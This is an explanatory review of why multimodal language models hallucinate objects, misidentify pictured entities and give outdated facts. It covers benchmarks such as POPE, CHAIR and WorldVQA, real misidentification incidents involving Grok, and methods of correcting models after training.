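# Hallucination and outdated knowledge in multimodal language models, and the case for correcting them after training

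## What is a multimodal language model, and in what ways can it be wrong about a picture?

A multimodal language model, also called a vision-language model, takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Search systems, digital assistants, educational tools and assistive technology use such models to answer questions about photographs, documents and charts. The answers read fluently even when they are wrong. A *hallucination* is a fluent answer that contradicts, or has no support in, the image or the facts about what it shows. A *stale answer* was once true but no longer is. Both can have several causes, and a repair that removes one cause may leave another in place.

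### From image to answer

A typical multimodal language model has three parts (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*). A *vision encoder* turns the image into a series of numerical vectors. A *projector*, usually a small network, converts those vectors into a form the language model can read. The *language backbone*, a text model, takes in the converted image and the question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

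Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give the same path as a formula. For an image x, the encoder E produces V = E(x), with one vector for each small patch of the image. The projector P produces Z = P(V), in which each patch vector has the same length as the vectors that stand for words in the backbone. The backbone f then assigns a probability to an answer a, given the image and a question q:

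p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here emb(q) is the question in vector form, and the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The backbone processes the patches the same way it processes words. The formula doesn't require the answer to depend on Z, and often it hardly does. Lee and colleagues attached an encoder to GLM-5.2, a text model, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. It answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.3% without them. Guessing would give 12.2%.

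Their system is an extreme case of an *adapter model*, which adds vision to a finished text model. The encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), the projector about 50 million and the text model 743 billion. Only the projector changed during training. More often, developers start with a separately trained encoder and text model, then update both on images and text.

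A *native model* learns from images and text from the start. In the procedure described in *More Than Seeing* (2026), a single model receives image patches interleaved with text and learns to predict the next token, with only the text tokens counting toward its training error. Some native models have no vision encoder at all. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), one projection layer feeds image patches directly to the language model. The same paper says adapter models are still more common. However, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* and found no inherent advantage in a separate image encoder. Models without one did better at small sizes and took less computation to train. The distinction matters for errors because an adapter model learns most of its facts from text before it processes any image,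 so its training may never have paired a fact about a person with that person's face.

### One photograph, one question

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of Lionel Messi and asks, "Which club does this person play for now?" If the user provides nothing else and the model cannot search, it must answer from *parametric knowledge*, the information it can produce from its weights alone. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the *knowledge cutoff*, so a model with a 2022 cutoff has no information about Messi's move to Inter Miami in 2023.

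Answering the question also takes two steps. *Recognition* links the image to the particular person, place or thing it shows, here Messi. *Recall* then retrieves a fact about that entity, here his club. Wu and colleagues call the knowledge used in the first step image-entity binding and that used in the second entity-entity relations, and they note that different parts of the network may handle them.

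Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models almost exactly this question in *MINED*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on facts that change over time. They scored the replies by *cover exact match*, which counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer word for word. This measure needs no human judge, but it is crude. If the reference is "Inter Miami CF", the reply "Inter Miami" is marked wrong, while a reply that lists every club of Messi's career is marked right.

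At least five different things can go wrong with the question, and most of them end in the name of a real football club.

| Failure | Possible answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Describing something that is not there | "Barcelona, from the crest on the shirt" (the shirt is plain) | Ask whether the picture shows a crest |
| Naming the wrong person | "This is Alexis Mac Allister, who plays for Liverpool" | Ask who the person is |
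| Naming the right person but recalling a wrong fact | "Messi plays for Boca Juniors" | Put Messi's name in the question |
| Giving a former club | "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" | Add a date to the question |
| Ignoring a correct document | "Paris Saint-Germain", with an article on the move to Miami attached | Ask with and without the document |

An invented crest is the easiest error to check, because all the evidence is in the picture. POPE, a well-known test of this kind, checks for mentions of objects that the image does not support. A fair test has to include questions about absent objects, or a model that always answered yes would get full marks. If the model still reports the crest when a blank image replaces the photograph, the crest came from the wording of the question and the backbone's learned tendencies. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a white canvas in this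 way in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* and removed from their test set every question that any of their four models could answer without the picture.

To test whether a model misnames what a picture shows, Vo and colleagues asked one yes/no question with the correct name and three with the names of similar entities, because they found free-form replies hard to grade. A model passed only if it said yes to the correct name and no to the other three. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) used another language model to read the written reasoning of four recent models and record which entity each had settled on. On 1,257 questions about pictured entities, 76.3% of the wrong answers followed a misidentification. When the researchers replaced the image with the entity's name in those cases, the models answered 84.9% correctly. Multiplying the two averages suggests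 that supplying the name would correct nearly two-thirds of the errors.

Vo and colleagues got different results on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models they tested failed the recognition check in 9.2 to 22.7% of cases and lacked the fact itself in roughly 37%. They used older models and different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Their check also only requires a model to confirm a name that the question supplies, which is easier than producing the name unaided, so a model can pass it and still count as a recognition failure by the method of Min and colleagues.

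Putting the name in the question ("Which club does Lionel Messi play for now?") means the model no longer has to recognize him. If it still answers Boca Juniors, where Messi never played, the fact is wrong or missing in the weights. Vo and colleagues call this an *unknown fact*. They call it an *unrecallable fact* when the model identifies the person in the picture but answers the original question correctly only once the name is supplied. Such cases made up 14.4 to 21.0% of the total on the same questions. The model could state the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture, and this failure has its own explanation inside the network. Supplying the name also corrects plain misidentification, so the two can be told apart only by first asking the model who is in the picture.

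Researchers also differ over what to do with the image once the question names the entity. Vo and colleagues keep it, as does *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025), which adds a control that pairs the original question with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. If the model still answered correctly, that would mean the question had revealed the entity. Even with such controls, the labels are approximate. Vo and colleagues warn that a model may pass the recognition check while its internal representation of the entity is too coarse to answer a question about it.

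A tester needs a dated list of past correct answers, as well as the current one, to tell a former club from an invented one. Jiang and colleagues kept such lists and asked each question in four variants. They counted a result as outdated if no variant produced the current correct answer and at least one produced a past one. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 53.5% of results were outdated, 28.0% were current and the rest were irrelevant.

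Adding a date to the question shows whether the newer fact is in the weights, because "now" has no fixed meaning for a model that does not have today's date. If the model answers Inter Miami when the question includes "on 1 January 2024", it had the fact, but the original wording did not elicit it. If it still answers Paris Saint-Germain, its training cutoff may well fall before the transfer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, scored 34.3 on questions with "currently" and 85.0 on questions with a specific date. They drew the dates from all the periods on record, so some of the dated questions concern older facts, and the gap probably overstates the effect of adding a date. Dates also helped in a text-only study of four models with public weights, which *ViAdminShift* (2026) summarizes. For 4.1 to 10.3% of changes in office, the models ranked an earlier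 office-holder above the current one, although they could still produce the newer name. Adding one line that stated the date restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of those cases.

A tester can find out whether a model ignores a document by asking the same question with and without it. The document must be correct for the date in question, because following an outdated one is the opposite mistake. Jiang and colleagues measured that mistake by attaching outdated texts to questions about the present. Qwen2-VL, a small open model from 2024, gave the text's outdated answer 77.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% when no text was attached. GPT-4.1 did so in 10.6% of cases, and in about another 12% it gave an answer that was neither correct nor in the text. A single test with one correct document can therefore show that a model ignores documents, but not that it relies on them too heavily.

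### Misrecognition and misreading

*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for correcting single facts, uses an older and simpler scheme that partly overlaps with this one. It splits what a model knows about a picture into two parts. The first is a pair (i, e), an image and the entity it shows. The second is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). When the entity in the pair is the subject of the triple, the two combine into (i, r, o), which in this example means that the person in the image plays for Inter Miami.

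*Misrecognition* is an error in the pair, as when the model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister and answers Liverpool. *Misreading* is an error in the triple after correct recognition and, despite its name, has nothing to do with reading text in an image. The answers Boca Juniors and Paris Saint-Germain would both count as misreadings, since Zhang and colleagues do not separate claims that were never true from claims that are out of date. Their scheme does not cover cases where the model invents a crest or ignores a document.

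The split matters because an edit can correct a model's answer without correcting the error behind it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in a photograph, and an edit that teaches it that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The edited model names the correct club for the player in the photograph, but it still cannot identify Messi, and it now has the wrong club for Mac Allister. A score based only on the final answer would count this as a success. An unedited model can also name the right club while misidentifying the player, if it mistakes Messi for an Inter Miami teammate.

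### A misidentified child

Such errors have had public consequences. In Gaza City on August 2, 2025, a photographer for the news agency AFP took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) recounts that the answer spread widely and that Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, faced accusations of disinformation. Grok eventually produced a reply admitting the error, but the next day it again placed the photograph in Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also placed it in Yemen, although Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles.

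The error appears to be a wrong name, along with a wrong place and date that fit it. The picture was days old, so it was almost certainly not in either model's training data. Without a search, the best answer a model could give was that it could not tell. It is not known why Grok answered Yemen.

Grok has made similar mistakes with other pictures. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced a photograph of a girl begging for food to the Associated Press, which had taken it in Gaza City that July. Grok had dated it to 2014 and placed it in Iraq, and users repeated the claim to dismiss reports of hunger. In March 2026, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok also labelled a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire as AI-made. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* lists a report that both Grok and Google's Gemini misidentified a photograph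 of graves in Minab, Iran, as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content online, both before and after it published its own articles on the claims. Fact-checkers look for failures, so we can't tell from these cases how common failures are.

### Correction after training

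Grok's relapse did not surprise Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, who told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot does not mean it will answer differently next time. The explanation does not change the chatbot's training. A lasting fix requires *post-training correction*, which means any repair to a model, or to the material it is given, after its main training has ended.

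There are four main ways to correct a model after training. *Fine-tuning* trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as photographs of players with their current clubs. *Preference training* shifts the model toward answers that people, or another model, rate more highly. *Knowledge editing* is meant to change the model's answer on a chosen fact without changing its other answers. *Retrieval* finds relevant documents or images when a question comes in and gives them to the model without changing its weights. Methods that change the weights risk *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities or knowledge when it trains on something new.

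The term "post-training" can be confusing here, because laboratories also use it for a regular stage in building a model, between the main training run and release. That stage uses some of the same techniques as correcting a trained model. Lee and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their projector on 131,072 conversations about images and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on mathematics problems in image form. They did this to build a model's vision, not to repair a particular error.

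The right correction for the Messi question depends on why the model named the wrong club. Retrieval can supply information about a transfer that happened after the cutoff. But if the model mistakes the man in the photograph for Mac Allister and searches for that name, it will find accurate, up-to-date articles about the wrong player.

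## Why do models report things that a picture does not show?

The invented crest on Messi's plain shirt is an example of *object hallucination*. Models also get the number, colour or position of real objects wrong, often for the same reasons. Some of these errors come from what a model has learned to expect, and others from visual detail that is lost or goes unused between the image and the answer. Misnaming a particular person or place is a separate problem.

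### Objects that usually appear together

Fire hydrants usually stand beside streets, so a model trained on ordinary photographs learns to associate the two. This association can help the model spot a hydrant half hidden behind a car, but it can also lead the model to report a hydrant in a street that has none.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models report an absent object when the picture shows something that often appears with it. The researchers had GPT-4 list such companions for each kind of object. They then took photographs without the object, used an object detector to rank them by how clearly they showed each companion, and asked several models whether the object was there. On COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, the open model Qwen3.5 wrongly answered yes for 6.8% of the photographs with the companion and 0.3% of those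 without it. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the rates were 11.2% and 1.4%. These figures use the companion that produced the largest gap for each object, so they show how strong the effect can get and overstate its typical size.

The same association also makes models miss objects that are in the picture. Llama 3.2 recognized a hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual settings such as a warehouse.

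Photographs with and without an object's usual companion may also differ in other ways. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, therefore edited individual photographs, replacing one object with an unlikely one, such as a bear standing on a pair of skis. They then asked models about an object that had stayed in the picture. Across nine models, accuracy on the remaining objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points, though traces of the editing could account for part of the fall.

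Neither experiment examines the models' training data. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) compares invented objects with counts from training data. In the two cases it reports, 20% and 16% of the invented objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data alongside something the caption had already named. Appearing together in the training data is therefore a cause, but the most frequent pairings alone do not explain most of the invented objects.

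These errors seem to come partly from the vision encoder, not just from the language backbone, which was trained on so much text about streets and hydrants. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone, and the classifiers also recognized objects less well without their usual companions. The gap was about as large as the one for a complete model, Qwen2-VL. That may be why better prompts did not solve the problem. Some reduced false reports, but a gap remained even when the prompt named the companion most likely to mislead the model.

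### Expectations that override the pixels

Knowing what an object normally looks like can also stop a model from reporting what a particular picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, producing a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes and a flag with a star missing. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the normal version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

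The expectation can also come from the rest of the picture rather than from training. The same researchers drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. These grids had never existed before, yet the models gave the correct count for that cell only 22.4% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

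Those models date from 2025, and some of the tests involved long counts that are hard in themselves. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used mostly small numbers and newer models. It has 554 pairs of images that differ only in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each image for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%, by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on the normal images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%).

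In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would be spread over many numbers. The models wrongly gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22 to 36% of the time when there were extra parts. Other kinds of question produce a similar drop. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones.

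Recognizing the object seems to be enough to trigger the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in the question with "animal", and the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. Vo, Dang and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing the background.

However, wording can have an effect of its own. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her face. With the original wording, "nose" had a probability of 0.998 from the words alone, and the model answered "nose". A rewording with the same meaning cut that probability to 0.148, and the model answered "face" when given the same picture.

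Simple remedies help only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy rose to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Vo, Dang and colleagues found that showing models examples of five-legged pumas did not help, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is more favourable about such examples.

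### Detail that disappears, and detail that goes unused

A model can also miss a detail because its encoder discarded it. If the encoder's outputs E(x₁) and E(x₂) are nearly the same for two different images, the backbone receives nearly the same input for both and cannot reliably answer a question that depends on how they differ.

When Tong, Liu and colleagues published *Eyes Wide Shut* in 2024, most open multimodal models used CLIP, an encoder that had learned to match images with captions. A caption rarely mentions which way a dog faces, so CLIP's training did little to make it record such details. The researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP represented as similar but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, represented as different. For each pair, they wrote a question about the visible difference and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both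 images. Every model they tested struggled, including GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best.

Later work has qualified this earlier result. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the encoder's output in three CLIP-based models by limiting how far it combined information from different parts of the image. The language backbone largely made up for the loss because the information was still there in a less processed form. It could not have restored a detail that no patch vector contained.

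Often, though, the encoder keeps the detail. Researchers check this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal vectors. In the tests by Vo, Dang and colleagues, a probe on the vision encoders of open models got 95.26% on leg counting, the task on which complete models scored about 2%. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had already reported a similar gap for questions such as whether two circles overlap. A probe is trained on the one question it has to answer, so a high score shows only that the information is present, not that the backbone, which has to handle any question, can easily extract it.

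Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tried to find where the information goes astray. They gave models tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two images, and compared the answers with a direct readout of the encoder. The models did much worse, often close to chance. The researchers then considered three explanations:

- The visual information might decay on its way through the backbone. They found that it remained readable throughout.
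- The prompts might be poor. Tuning the prompts brought only small gains.
- The backbone might not make use of what it receives. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the backbone separately, fine-tuning the backbone helped most.

They concluded that the backbone was the bottleneck. The first finding may not hold for every task. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the information needed to outline objects built up over the first two-thirds of the backbone's layers and then dropped steeply.

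Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VLMs Need Words* that whether a model uses the information it has about a visual detail depends on whether that detail has a name. They showed models a marked point on an object in one photograph and asked for the matching point in another. Some points had ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Matching the points by directly comparing the model's internal vectors gave 68.6% and 61.6%. So the model left much more of the available information unused when it couldn't turn the task into words.

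With random squiggles instead of familiar shapes, the same model got 57.1% right when it answered immediately and 37.7% when it reasoned first. Its written descriptions of the squiggles were often wrong and led it to wrong answers.

Changing what the backbone attends to provides further evidence. *Attention* is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the relevant parts of the image 35.2% more attention when it counted correctly than when it did not. Increasing the attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, without giving the models any new information. That gain is small, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, so weak attention is at most part of the explanation. Liu et al. (2026) also improved accuracy in four families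 of models in *Seeing but Not Believing* by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers had picked out as evidence.

### Longer answers

Attention to the image also weakens as an answer grows. In *IKOD* (2025), the share of attention going to the image fell by 53 to 80% between the start and the end of an answer in seven of eight models, and by 26% in the eighth. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because the attention weights add up to one and every new word adds a token that takes a share.

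A more direct test is to remove the image and see how much the model's next word changes. *CRoPS* (2026) defines a measure of this at step t of an answer:

VD(t) = (1/√2) · ‖√P − √Q‖₂

Here P is the model's list of probabilities for the next word with the image, and Q is the list without it. The measure is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. It fell sharply as answers got longer, so by the end of a long description the model was writing mostly from its own earlier words.

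According to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), hallucination was markedly more common among the 30% of words with the least attention to the image. This correlation does not show that low attention causes the errors. A description usually starts with the obvious objects and moves on to small or doubtful ones, which would produce more errors late in the answer even if attention stayed constant. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) also provides evidence against length as the sole cause, since changing the image or the accompanying text made errors appear earlier in the response.

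### How researchers count the errors

CHAIR, which dates from 2018, scores free descriptions. A program finds the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with a list of those in the picture. The main ratio, CHAIRi, is

CHAIRi = mentions of objects that are not in the picture / all mentions of objects

Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dog, a frisbee, a car and a backpack, and a model writes, "A man throws a frisbee to a dog while another dog sleeps under a bench." The caption mentions five objects (man, frisbee, dog, dog, bench), and only the bench is not on the list, so CHAIRi is 1/5, or 20%. A second ratio, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one such error, and this caption counts toward it.

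CHAIR can also miss errors in this example. If the photograph has only one dog, the sleeping dog is invented too, but CHAIR doesn't count it as an error because "dog" is on the list. A caption that stopped after "A man throws a frisbee" would get a perfect score despite leaving out the dog, the car and the backpack. To measure such omissions, researchers also report *recall*, the share of the listed objects that the caption names. It is 3/5 for the full caption and 2/5 for the short one.

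POPE, from 2023, tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" instead of free text. Half the questions are about absent objects, which POPE selects in three ways. *Random* questions use any absent object, such as a toaster for the park photograph. *Popular* questions use absent objects that are common in the whole collection, such as a chair. *Adversarial* questions use absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a ball. These are usually the hardest because models have learned to associate those objects with each other.

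POPE no longer separates models well. Xu and colleagues found that seven open models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 85.9% and 88.7% on it. InternVL2.5 had the highest POPE score but the lowest score, 78.8%, on the set that included edited photographs.

HallusionBench tests whether a model's answer depends on the picture by pairing a chart, map or optical illusion with a copy edited to change the correct answer. A model that answers from memory gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. The benchmark has 346 images and 1,129 questions. GPT-4V, the best model in the original tests, scored 31.4% when it had to answer a question correctly for every version of an image. By April 2026, Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Assessment on HallusionBench* listed 70.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, 66.7% for the largest Qwen3-VL and 63.2% for GPT-5 mini. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* also ranks Qwen3.5-27B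 first, among 16 models. Both sites report "accuracy", which may be more lenient than the paired score, so the improvement since GPT-4V is probably smaller than the gap between these scores.

Newer tests give little sign that models hallucinate less from one version to the next. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the hallucination rate in the object category was 21.7% for GPT-5 and 22.5% for GPT-5.2. It was 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

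### What preference training changes

The standard way to reduce object hallucination after training is to show the model pairs of answers to the same question, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ that usually contains more errors. Most methods use a version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Nothing in the formula requires the model to examine the picture more carefully. It can also reduce the loss by leaving out doubtful objects.

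*Say Less, Hallucinate Less* (Hansang Lee, 2026) tested whether this happens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, and in four public versions that other groups had trained on preferences. Each of the five models wrote detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs.

| Version | CHAIRi | Recall | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 |
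| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 |

All four made fewer false mentions but also named fewer of the objects that were there. The captions did not become much shorter. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original's, but they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2.

Lee measured how much of the improvement came from saying less by making the original model stop earlier. Lee raised the score of the token that ends an answer until the original's recall matched that of each trained version, then compared their errors. RLAIF-V had reduced CHAIRi by 11.0 points, but at equal recall it was only 4.26 points better than the original model. Early stopping therefore reproduced the other 6.74 points, or 61% of the gain. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the shares were 77% and 86%. On a second set of 500 photographs, the three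 shares ranged from 58% to 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small to divide reliably.

When Lee made the trained versions write more, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2 to 9% of their lost recall, and 94 to 96% of the additional mentions repeated objects the captions had already named. Yet the original model's caption of the same photograph included nearly half of the objects these versions missed. Lee restored recall almost completely by adding the original model's more confident mentions to the new captions. More than half of the added objects were wrong, but the combined captions still had a slightly lower share of invented objects than the original model's captions.

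On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the original model. Lee reproduced that score almost exactly by adjusting the original model's tendency to answer yes rather than no, so the training had mainly changed that tendency.

These results concern one old model and one prompt, and newer models may trade errors against omissions differently. At equal recall, RLAIF-V still had a CHAIRi 4 to 5 points lower than the original, so part of the benefit was real. But *DA-DPO* (2026) found that ordinary preference training weakened general abilities while reducing hallucination, and that giving more weight to difficult pairs limited the damage. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) argues that models trained with existing preference methods fail to make full use of their input, which for a multimodal model includes the picture.

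### Why a new fact does not repair an error of sight

In the tests with altered animals, the models had already learned that pumas have four legs, and this led them to give the wrong answer for a puma with five. Changing the fact to "pumas have five legs" would correct the answer for that picture but make it wrong for every normal photograph of a puma. The edit would fail because it applies to all pictures of pumas, while the answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" has to depend on the picture.

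A document has the same limitation. An article about Inter Miami's crest can describe the crest, but it can't show whether the crest is on the shirt in the photograph. It may even strengthen the model's expectation that the crest is there. When Vo, Dang and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", into the altered images, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. Further training on new facts can also lower a model's scores on POPE and HallusionBench.

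Shahgir and colleagues found that one kind of new knowledge did help. After they taught models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes, the models matched those shapes much better. But the models had to learn from images which visual pattern each name referred to. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better and did not depend on names.

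## Why do models fail on pictures of things they know about in words?

A model can answer many text questions about Lionel Messi correctly and still give a wrong answer about his photograph. It may not recognize him, or it may recognize him but fail to produce a fact that it states correctly when the question contains his name. Naming tests show that the first failure is common even in the best models. Researchers have partly traced the second to the order in which a model's layers process information.

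### Tests that ask only for a name

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tests whether models can name what is in a picture. Its 3,500 questions, such as "What bird is in the picture?" (a chestnut shortwing), cover nine categories, including nature, landmarks, products, logos and public figures. No question requires the model to read text in the image, do arithmetic or know a second fact.

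An answer has to be as specific as the question requires. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise and the question asks for the breed, "dog" is wrong. The researchers excluded images with labels or watermarks. They also excluded images that nearly matched ones in two large public collections, LAION and Common Crawl, because a model might have memorized those. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 157 of 160 sampled answers.

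Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 47.4%, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%. Most models did best on sports and brands. They often gave only a general word, such as "flower", on nature and culture.

The researchers used both leading models to build the test. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture supported its answer, and Kimi helped suggest entities to include. This may have favoured pictures Gemini could interpret and entities Kimi knew about. However, a GPT model also suggested entities, and OpenAI's models scored far lower, so a role in building the test did not guarantee a high score.

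### Why 47% is not an everyday success rate

Zhou and colleagues filtered out many easy questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's results on their test do not mean that it misnames half of what people photograph. They gave the candidate questions to five leading models, threw out every question that all five answered correctly, and then removed some of the remaining easy ones at random. In the final set, 28% of the questions were ones that no model had answered correctly.

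Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, and 80 of those are so easy that every model gets them right. If the 80 are removed, the model answers 10 of the remaining 20, and its score drops from 90% to 50%. Scores on a test without the easy questions can rank models on hard cases, but a user can't infer from them how often to expect a wrong name.

The totals also exclude the 14% of questions that are about people, so they don't measure how well models handle photographs like the one of Messi. Closed models refused to name people so often that the researchers dropped the category from every model's total. They attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules, so a refusal does not show that a model failed to recognize the person. The open models did answer, and their scores on this category ranged from 7.4 for a small Kimi model to 50.9 for Kimi K2.5.

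Developers have since reported totals above 50%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reports 53.0% for Seed2.1 Pro, 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34.6% for GPT-5.5. Moonshot's July announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) lists 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3 and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures come from a variant called "ForceAnswer", which presumably requires the model to give an answer. GPT-5.5 scores about four points higher in Moonshot's table than in ByteDance's, so small differences between the two tables mean little.

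### Rare things

Harder questions tend to concern rarer things. Zhou and colleagues looked up how often each name occurs in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of images and captions from the web. The names that all or most of the five models got right were concentrated among the most frequent, while those that few or none got right were spread further down the list. The researchers also had people review the hardest questions a second time to rule out ambiguous images and wrong labels. They conclude that models fail on these questions because they lack knowledge of rare things, rather than because the pictures are unclear.

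How often a name appears in the training data is an imperfect measure of what a model has had the chance to learn. A historian may appear in thousands of documents but hardly any captioned photographs. A model trained on those documents could answer questions about the historian's books but would have had little chance to connect the name with the face. Rare species can also be hard to identify because many have close relatives that look almost the same. A link between rarity and difficulty therefore does not show how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of captioned pictures and how much from similar-looking species.

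### High confidence in wrong names

A wrong name would do less harm if the model signalled doubt. Zhou and colleagues asked five models for their best guess at each name, along with a confidence between 0 and 100%. They grouped the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

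Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 20 answers with 55% confidence and gets 5 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 45 points in the first bin and 30 in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42 points.

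A second measure, the *slope*, is how much accuracy rises as confidence rises. In this example, accuracy goes from 25% to 50% while confidence goes from 55% to 95%, so the slope is 25/40, or about 0.63. According to Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA*, the ideal ECE is 0 and the ideal slope is 1.

Every model was far too confident. Kimi K2.5 did best, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 37.9 points and a slope of 0.55. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECE of 44.0 and gave a confidence of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases, whether or not it was right. The largest Qwen3-VL model had an ECE of 69.0 and a slope of only 0.25, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors.

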